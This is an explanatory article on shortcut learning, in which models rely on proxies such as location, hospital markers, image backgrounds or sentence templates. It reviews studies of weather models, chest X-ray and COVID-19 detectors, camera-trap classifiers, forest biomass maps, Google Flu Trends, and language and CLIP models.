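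The AI weather and climate models in Höver and colleagues' study failed the tests and gave physically unrealistic results. This was true of both fully learned models and hybrids, which combine learned parts with physical equations. Höver and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned statistical relationships tied to particular places instead of the principles of atmospheric physics. They recommend using the tests during development, and argue that a model probably cannot generalise to a future climate unless it also generalises across space.

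Failure under a rotation in longitude is stronger evidence that a network relies on location than failure under an east–west mirror image. A rotation in longitude only changes where the map begins, and a mirror image across the equator keeps the planet's direction of spin. An east–west mirror image reverses the spin and therefore the deflection of the winds. A network without an input for the direction of spin could fail this test because it had correctly learned how winds turn on the real Earth.

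The result for hybrids is surprising because some of them seemed protected by design. *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time*, a project description, notes that NeuralGCM applies its learned correction to one column of air at a time. In principle, the correction can learn from a winter in Spain and apply what it learned to a summer in Britain, because it isn't given the column's location. The description also noted that nobody had yet shown this, and proposed flipping the hemispheres as a test. However, the network can infer a column's location from clues such as the height of the ground and the angle of the sun, so limiting its field of view may not be enough.

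An experiment on a different kind of model shows that reliance on position can be hard to detect. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) trained three networks that differed only in how they represented position and wind direction. Like many global models, they divided the globe into the six faces of an inflated cube. The three performed similarly on this grid. The researchers then turned the cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners and edges fell over different parts of the Earth, and ran three-hour forecasts without further training.

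The network with a standard way of encoding position nearly tripled its error in water vapour. It also produced a spurious band of tropical rain, which raised tropical rainfall by 75%. The other two networks used an encoding designed for the sphere. Their tropical rainfall stayed within 10% of its original value, and their water vapour error rose by about half. The one that also rotated the wind directions to match the grid showed the fewest faults. The Earth had not changed in this experiment, so the failure came from a dependence on the grid, which does not affect the weather.

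### Forecasts in colder and warmer years

Learned models can still forecast well in a somewhat different climate. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested three leading models of the time, all trained mainly on weather from 1979 to 2018. These were AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. The researchers started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049, using a physics-based model to simulate 2049. Compared with 2023, 1955 was about 1.4 K colder and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer.

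The models made skilful forecasts of the air temperature near the surface in all three years. But several of the forecasts also drifted towards the climate of the training data:

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Warmed by 0.3 K over ten days | Almost no drift | Cooled by 0.04 K a day |
| GraphCast | Warmed by 0.3 K over ten days | Almost no drift | Almost no drift in the global average |
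| Pangu-Weather | Cooled by 0.03 K a day | Cooled by 0.03 K a day | Cooled by 0.07 K a day |

Pangu-Weather cooled in every climate, so only about 0.04 K a day of its cooling in 2049 can be attributed to the warmer world. GraphCast's average temperature stayed steady in 2049 only because it cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans, and the two errors cancelled out. Over land, the drift of all three models resembled the map of differences between the present and the simulated future, which suggests that the drift was strongest where the climate had changed most.

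The clearest link between the models' errors and location involves sea ice. In forecasts for 2049, all three models strongly cooled the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the physics-based simulation had lost much of its ice. The models have no input for sea ice. In the training data, ice usually covered this area, so its location was a reliable sign of cold air, and the forecasts returned to those temperatures. A model trained to minimize average error may also drift like this without any specific fault. As a forecast becomes less certain, the guess with the smallest expected error moves towards the normal value for that place and season in the training years.

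The flipped-globe results and the skilful forecasts are compatible. A world 1.5 K warmer still has its mountains, coasts and poles in the same places, so nearly everything a network has learned about each place remains useful for a ten-day forecast. Each forecast also starts from an accurate description of the warmer atmosphere, and the models have little time to drift from it. Höver and colleagues tested a far stranger world, but their test exposes a reliance on location that matters more when a model runs for decades and the conditions at each place change.

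Rackow and colleagues' test may also have been easier because the physics-based model that generated the 2049 data belongs to the same family as the one that produced the data for AIFS and GraphCast's final training. AIFS had smaller errors in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in those of its 2023 forecasts, and the researchers suspect this is because the two physics-based models are related.

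A poster by Amiramjadi compares NeuralGCM, AIFS and GraphCast across climates up to 2049. In every climate, each model's predicted departures from normal conditions correlated above 0.6 with the actual ones until the fifth or sixth day, but skill fell sharply in several regions at high latitudes and high altitudes.

At least one of these models also appears to have learned more than the usual weather at each place. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) gave Pangu-Weather four artificial problems with well-known outcomes, including steady heating in the tropics and the growth of a hurricane. Each problem began with a local disturbance, because physics limits how fast its effects can spread. The model's responses to all four were physically realistic, at least qualitatively. A network that had learned only the usual weather at each place would probably not have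 produced them. The experiments did not move the continents or the poles, so they do not show how far the model's physics depends on their usual positions.

### From coarse maps to local detail

Global models are too coarse for many local decisions, so researchers train networks to add detail, a step called **downscaling**. A network might turn a weather map with points 25 kilometres apart into one with points every few kilometres. The detail depends on hills, coasts and typical winds, which differ between regions.

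*Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models* (2025) trained three modern downscaling networks on central Europe and tested them on two unseen regions, one covering Iberia and Morocco and the other northern Scandinavia. All three did significantly worse there. Changing the training objective to reward realistic small-scale patterns, in particular the right amount of variation at each spatial scale, reduced both the loss of accuracy in new regions and the violations of physical consistency. This suggests that part of the problem was how the networks produced fine detail, since the new objective added no information about the unseen regions.

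The same weakness can affect models applied to a future climate. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, a benchmark described in the review of AI for weather and climate, downscaling networks trained only on past climate could underestimate future change. Adding data from warmer climates to the training improved them, as it had for the convection networks. Developers have to take this extra data from simulations because there are no observations of the future. They can then treat one detailed simulation as the real world and test the network on a warmer period or an extreme withheld from training.

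The inputs can also change without any warming. A network may be trained on coarse maps made by blurring detailed ones, so that every input matches its answer exactly. In use, it receives maps from a global climate model, which has errors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that downscaling can fail when these inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs, and that future simulations can then produce artefacts. Many researchers therefore correct the climate model's errors in a separate step before adding detail. The review finds that learned corrections do not yet have a clear advantage over established statistical ones. Statistical methods can be better at reproducing the range of values at each point, while learned ones can be better at reproducing patterns across the map. Combining them can do better than either alone.

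## Hospitals, camera sites and ecological maps

Networks that read X-rays or wildlife photographs do not receive their data on a map, as global weather networks do, but the picture often contains clues to where it was taken. If a disease or an animal is more common in some places, a network can score well by recognising the place instead of the disease or the animal.

### Which hospital made the X-ray

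In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to recognise signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They kept X-rays from a third, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, for an out-of-distribution test. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

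The study measures performance by the **AUC**, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from its two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A rule that ignores the lungs can get most of the way to 0.931. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia did. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of

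(1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for this rule.

They then trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network did not need the token. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

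To test whether the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a proxy, the researchers built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
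| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was associated with pneumonia, the better the detectors did on new images from the same hospitals. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the design held the other obvious differences constant. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the confidence interval for the most lopsided training set (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

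Despite the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, the jointly trained network did no worse in Indiana than within either training hospital. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The 0.931 came from a test that combined images from both training hospitals, so the network gained from ranking one hospital's images against the other's, which a test at a single hospital cannot reward. The combined test therefore overstated how well the network could detect lung disease at any of the three sites.

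This kind of shortcut cannot explain every drop in the study. A network trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither could have learned a difference between hospitals, because each was trained on images from only one. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels followed different standards too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

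Training within one hospital does not remove the problem entirely. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency-department images with no errors in 6,254 cases. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

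### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers had X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup by combining 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images came from different repositories but the same region, Valencia in Spain.

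| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and websites plus NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues had expected a smaller drop in performance with the Spanish data, but the drop was at least as large. The two Spanish repositories cover different periods, and one comes from a single hospital while the other comes from many.

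The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did not transfer any better, which counts against excess model capacity as the cause. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

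Attribution maps highlighted the left and right side markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also edited the images. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the network's estimate for the negative patient from about one in a million to 50%, but lowered its estimate for the positive patient only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Repeating the edits on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the network relied on the markers more generally.

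Cropping the images to remove the markers and retraining did not improve performance at the other hospitals. The swapping experiment indicates that the markers did matter, and DeGrave and colleagues think it more likely that there were many redundant cues and the network switched to others. Training on Spanish positive and negative images from a better-matched pair of repositories improved the score on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80.

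Some proxies may still work at new hospitals. In both datasets, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly. The detectors could therefore have used sex to improve their scores in both tests. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the loss of about half the score above chance, but they inferred that proxies also contributed to the rest. They did not measure how much of the remaining score came from sex or posture.

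Later work found that the problem depends on how a dataset was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each measured one property of an image, such as its sharpness, and checked whether that property alone separated positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested.

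Scores can also rise at new sites for reasons unrelated to proxies. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a model whose AUC was 5–11% higher on outside images. The outside set contained more images on which the human readers agreed, so its labels were cleaner. Likewise, noisier labels in an outside test can lower a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut.

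### Age, sex and race

A patient's age, sex or race can act as a proxy when disease rates differ between groups, and networks can predict all three from an X-ray far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers can remove such shortcuts and whether the fix holds in new settings. They trained 3,456 models on a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or to recognise that an image showed nothing wrong.

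To measure how much demographic information a model had extracted, Yang and colleagues froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. They then compared how often the model failed to diagnose sick patients in each group. This rate differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose features contained more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases they report. They acknowledge that a model may not use the information it encodes, so these correlations do not prove that demographic shortcuts cause the gaps.

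The corrections worked in Boston. One method trains mainly on the group with the worst results, and another penalises a model if a second network can recover the patient's group from the model's features. Without correction, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The corrected models closed this gap with about the same overall AUC.

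Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston usually had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. In five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute they compared, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

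In an example with the roles of the collections changed, a model trained on California X-rays wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at nearly the same rate in California. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The larger increase for women need not mean that a sex shortcut had returned, because Yang and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between the collections in images, patients and disease rates.

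A developer with data from one hospital can still improve the chance that a model will be fair elsewhere. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, condition and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information gave smaller gaps between groups than choosing the model that looked fairest in training. But fairer models were sometimes less accurate by other measures, and their predicted probabilities matched the real rates less equally across groups. Removing an attribute can also be the wrong goal, as with breast cancer, where sex is a causal factor that a model should use.

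These gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading model that had learned from X-rays paired with text. In five international datasets, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. It also encoded far more demographic information than the radiologists could extract, but finding both the gaps and the encoding does not establish that one causes the other.

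Other evidence from 2026 concerns patients whose diseases differ from those in the training data. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that international software for reading chest X-rays serves former miners in southern Africa poorly. It names shortcuts as one cause, along with differences in how disease appears in these patients and how clinics take the images. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* covers a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Some models predicted a mutation in the BRAF gene from signs of microsatellite instability, a different tumour feature that often accompanies it. Their predictions become unreliable in patients who have one without the other.

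### Animals at familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Ecologists count wild animals with **camera traps**, which take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures show the same trees and rocks. If a camera stands beside a coyote trail, that background becomes a proxy for coyotes.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how well a network recognizes animals at new camera locations. They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest so that the same species would occur throughout, and trained the network to name 15 kinds of animal using pictures from ten of the locations. The in-distribution test used pictures taken at those ten locations on other days, and the out-of-distribution test used pictures from nine locations the network had never seen.

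| Input to the network | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of pictures as right if any one is right | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Cropping out most of the background halved the difference between the two error rates, from 22 to 11 points, as one would expect if the background had misled the network. But the error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. The crops still contained some background, and new locations also differ in lighting, viewing angle and whether the camera uses infrared or a white flash. Beery and colleagues did not paste the same animal onto different backgrounds, so their experiment cannot separate these causes.

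They judged that a different mix of species was unlikely to explain the gap, because the overall mix was similar at the training and new locations. But individual cameras had very different mixes, so a network could still have learned to recognise a particular camera and favour the animals common there, just as the pneumonia detector favoured Mount Sinai. This would help at the ten training locations but not at the nine others.

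More training pictures from the same cameras helped little at new locations. Networks trained on a quarter, a half and all of the cropped training pictures named 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% of animals correctly there. The researchers estimated that a network would need about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

Detecting animals transferred better to new locations than identifying their species. Detectors that only drew boxes around animals lost about six or seven points of average precision at new locations, and almost nothing when they could use a whole burst of pictures. Many current systems therefore use one network to find animals at any location and another to identify the species in the cropped picture. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports that, in a large comparison, identifying species from crops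 instead of whole photographs improved the average score across species by about 25%.

### The WILDS benchmark and recent field tests

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face new environments, turned the camera-trap problem into a standard test called iWildCam. It contains 203,029 pictures of 182 species from 323 cameras in several countries, and tests models on pictures from cameras not used in training. The usual score is **macro F1**. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right with the share of that species' pictures it identifies correctly. Macro F1 averages these values, so rare species count as much as common ones. A score of 100 is perfect.

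*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares recent methods on a medium-sized version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

| Method | Macro F1 at training cameras | Macro F1 at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary further training | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Penalty for aligning with spurious text descriptions | 50.1 | 37.1 |
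| Penalty for using features that the original model did not use | 49.6 | 38.1 |

CLIP without further training scored slightly higher on pictures from new cameras than on those from familiar ones, so the new pictures are probably not harder in themselves, though scores this low are weak evidence. Ordinary further training created a gap of 11.6 points. The method that scored highest on new cameras improved both scores by about the same amount, so the gap was still 11.5 points. Its 2.5-point advantage over ordinary training is not much larger than the 1.6-point variation between its own training runs.

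Some methods use information from outside the training cameras. *AutoFT* (2024) used a small amount of data from one outside environment to choose the training objective, and achieved the best results at the time on two WILDS benchmarks. With such data, a developer no longer has to guess which variables will remain reliable elsewhere.

Results from field tests are more varied. In an older study that Fergus cites, which used 47,279 pictures from Canadian national parks, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. Fergus fine-tuned a model on 28 British classes and tested it on volunteers' pictures from other sites. It named 88.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 56.5% and 59.0% for two large general models. But most of this advantage arose because the general models often gave a broader label, such as "squirrel", where the test required red or grey. When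 both were scored on the coarser labels of DeepFaune, one of the general models, DeepFaune was right 91.4% of the time and the British model 88.8%.

Even this careful test nearly suffered from leakage, because 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test pictures also appeared in the training archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained one. In a stricter comparison, using only contributors with no overlapping pictures, three related models all scored close to 90%. These scores show that a model can now name common animals at unfamiliar British sites fairly reliably, but they don't measure the gap between training sites and new ones, because there is no matching score at the training sites.

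A fixed camera can also become a new environment over time. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested models on images from 546 cameras in chronological order. BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a very wide range of species, was more than 90% accurate at 161 of the cameras but only 50% to 80% accurate at 162 others.

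Training a model further on a camera's own past pictures can make it less accurate on that camera's later ones. In a detailed study of 20 cameras, simple further training on everything up to a given month reduced average accuracy in the following period from 75.8% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell at every camera. Species come and go with the seasons and the vegetation changes, so last month's common animal is a poor guess for next month. The test also counted each species equally, which penalises a model that has learned to favour common animals. With a training method that changed fewer of the model's weights and corrected for rare species, average accuracy rose to 82.2%.

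### How nearby forest plots inflate a score

A map of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, begins with measurements from scattered plots. A model learns to predict biomass from satellite images and climate data, then fills in the rest of the map. Researchers often test such a model on plots that they have set aside at random. This can give a high score even if the satellite and climate data say little about biomass, for the following reasons:

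1. Two plots a few kilometres apart usually have similar biomass, because they share soil, rainfall and a history of logging. This is **spatial autocorrelation**, the tendency of values at nearby places to resemble each other.
2. If the researchers choose the test plots at random, almost every test plot has a training plot nearby.
3. Rainfall, altitude and temperature vary smoothly, so their combination at a plot can identify its neighbourhood, much as an address would.
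4. A flexible model can therefore recognise the neighbourhood and give an answer close to the biomass of the nearest training plots.

The test then measures how similar neighbours are. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that the correlation in biomass between two plots h kilometres apart in a hypothetical forest is exp(−h/40). If the only useful information is the biomass of one neighbouring plot, the best linear prediction explains a share of the variation equal to the square of that correlation.

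| Distance to the neighbouring plot | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.88 | 78% |
| 20 km | 0.61 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.29 | 8% |
| 120 km | 0.05 | 0.2% |

Ploton and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On randomly chosen test plots, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. With **spatial test splits**, which keep a distance between training and test plots, it explained almost none. Biomass in their data was correlated over about 120 kilometres, so a small gap would not have made the test plots independent of the training plots.

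Two other effects may have contributed to the fall. Removing a whole region from training can also remove its combinations of rainfall and soil, so the model has to extrapolate. Dense forests are also hard to tell apart in satellite images, because closed canopies look much the same. The model may therefore have had no good core variable to learn, like the rain forecaster with the noisy index.

Wadoux and colleagues (2021) objected to the remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map of a region that contains the sampled plots has to be accurate across that region, including near the plots. A random sample of test points from the whole region estimates this accuracy correctly, whether or not nearby values are correlated. In their simulations with biomass maps, spatial splits made the maps look much less accurate than they were. Random splits of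 the available plots can still make a map look more accurate than it is if the plots are clustered, since most of the map is then far from any plot.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. If the map covers the forest between the plots, the model can legitimately borrow from neighbouring plots, and a random sample of that forest is the right test. If the map extends to a forest without plots, the model has no neighbours to borrow from, and only a test that separates the training and test regions resembles the task. Ploton and colleagues' result also matters to anyone who reads the model as evidence that rainfall or canopy colour determines biomass, because the good score on a random test does not support that conclusion.

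### Coordinates and catchments as inputs

Some modellers include location as an input to the network or random forest, either as latitude and longitude or as distances to fixed points. In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà and colleagues (2024) used simulations to examine when this helps. They varied the arrangement of the training points and the strength of the spatial pattern that the other inputs left unexplained.

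Location improved predictions within the sampled area when the unexplained pattern was strong and the training points were spread randomly or evenly. In other cases it made no difference or made the predictions worse. Models that used location did badly in new areas. A decision tree splits its data at thresholds, such as "east of 3 degrees longitude". Any point east of all the training plots falls on the same side of every longitude threshold as the easternmost plot, so the tree treats their longitudes as the same.

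Testing on random splits of the training data generally favoured models with location inputs, even where these inputs made predictions worse. Splits that imitated the distances between the training points and the places on the final map ranked the models correctly.

Location coordinates helped to map air temperature in mainland Spain because weather stations are well spread and temperature changes smoothly from place to place. They did not help to map fine-particle pollution, because the stations that measure it are clustered and pollution has a weaker spatial pattern.

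Location can enter river-flow models less visibly. These networks receive daily weather and often a fixed description of each catchment, the land that drains into the river, including features such as slope, soil and forest cover. The description is meant to help the network learn how the land turns rain into flow. But with only a few hundred catchments, each description is unique, so the network could also use it to identify the catchment.

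In *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) compared networks with and without these descriptions on several hundred American catchments. Most of the performance came from the weather data, and the descriptions contributed little, especially at catchments absent from training. This result fits the name-tag explanation, but it would also occur if the descriptions were too crude to capture how water moves underground, or if the weather data already contained most of the same information.

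### Search terms that followed the winter

Time can serve as a proxy, just as place can. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of U.S. doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. A faster estimate would have been useful because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its official figures with a delay of a week or two.

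In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Estimates from a model based on those terms had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures from a later period not used in training.

That test period, from March 2007 to May 2008, was new, but its flu season came in winter like the earlier ones, and many other things also rise and fall with winter. Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that the developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu. They call the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, the search was very likely to find terms that matched the flu figures but had no connection to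 flu.

Flu did not follow its usual winter pattern in 2009, when a new strain spread in spring and summer. The original system missed this wave, and Google later revised it. The miss is the clearest sign that the system had relied partly on the season, since searches prompted by flu itself should have risen in June as they would in January.

The revised system later made the opposite error, overestimating flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, it predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Reliance on winter does not explain these errors well, because flu was in season. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes Google had made to its search service, such as suggesting additional search terms, which could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news reports may also have led healthy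 people to search. In either case, the relation between searches and illness had changed after training.

Comparing Google Flu Trends with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem early. Lazer and colleagues predicted each week's flu level from CDC figures that were two weeks old, with an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, so the searches did contain information about flu that the CDC figures lacked.

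## Proxies in language models, image-text models and agents

The X-ray and camera-trap networks each learned one task from a limited set of sites. Large language and image-text models train on billions of sentences or pictures from many sources, so a proxy that holds in one source may fail in another. Li's analysis of the rain forecaster suggests that this variety may help, because the forecaster stops relying on humidity once enough of its training days come from the valley. But the extra data must include cases where the proxy fails, so adding more photographs of polar bears on snow would not help.

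Experiments with large models mostly fit that condition. Larger models tend to make fewer errors overall, but some still follow a proxy in nearly every trial where the proxy conflicts with the right answer. In several comparisons, a smaller model or one with better-chosen training data relied on the proxy less.

### Sentence structure in place of meaning

Questions about where a place is follow a few familiar sentence patterns, so a language model could learn to recognise a geography question by its grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) define a sentence's template as the order of its parts of speech. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but has the same template as "Where is Paris located?", and a model they prompted with it still answered "France".

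The model might simply have memorised that Paris goes with France. To separate the possibilities, the researchers built training data in which they controlled the grammar:

1. They took 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. The facts covered 17 kinds of relation in four subject areas: places, people, organisations and creative works.
2. They gave each kind of relation its own template. The wording was always neutral, as in "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that the words gave no clue to the subject.
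3. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model that had already trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. They asked for the same facts in the familiar template and in a template from another subject area.

They also varied the words. The table gives accuracy with the familiar template, followed by accuracy with the foreign one.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
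|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |

Replacing words with their antonyms changed a sentence's meaning but hardly affected accuracy as long as the structure stayed the same. Using a structure from another subject area roughly halved accuracy, and the model with 13 billion parameters lost as much as the one with 1 billion. Larger models did handle paraphrases within the familiar subject area better, with accuracy rising from 0.53 to 0.84. Accuracy was low when random words filled the structure, so structure alone was not enough, despite the Paris example.

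The neutral wording makes the result harder to interpret. Apart from the name, only the sentence's structure indicated which relation the question was about. A model that treated a genre-style sentence as a question about genre was using information that had always been valid in training. The experiment therefore measures reliance on structure well, but it may overstate how often this reliance causes errors in ordinary use, where the words usually name the relation.

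Shaib and colleagues also tested models on FlanV2, a public collection of instruction examples used to train OLMo-2-7B. For each item, they tried several prompt templates and counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. They then replaced words with synonyms. In labeling texts as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

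Part of that drop comes from the sorting, because a prompt that produced a wrong answer will often produce another when some of its words are replaced with synonyms, whatever caused the first error. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

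### Animals against unusual backgrounds

A CLIP model, trained on captioned pictures, can name an object in a photograph without further training. It compares the photograph with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each possible label, and picks the label that matches best. If pictures with captions about polar bears usually show snow, the snow can contribute to the match with the label "polar bear".

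The CounterAnimal test measures this effect. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The researchers collected recent wildlife photographs, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The test covers 45 kinds of animal in about 13,000 photographs. The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures in the sky and 42% in trees.

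The table shows other CLIP models, in increasing order of size from B through L and H to bigG. LAION-2B and DataComp-1B are sets of captioned web images, the second strictly filtered for quality. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
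| L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| L/14, OpenAI's original data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

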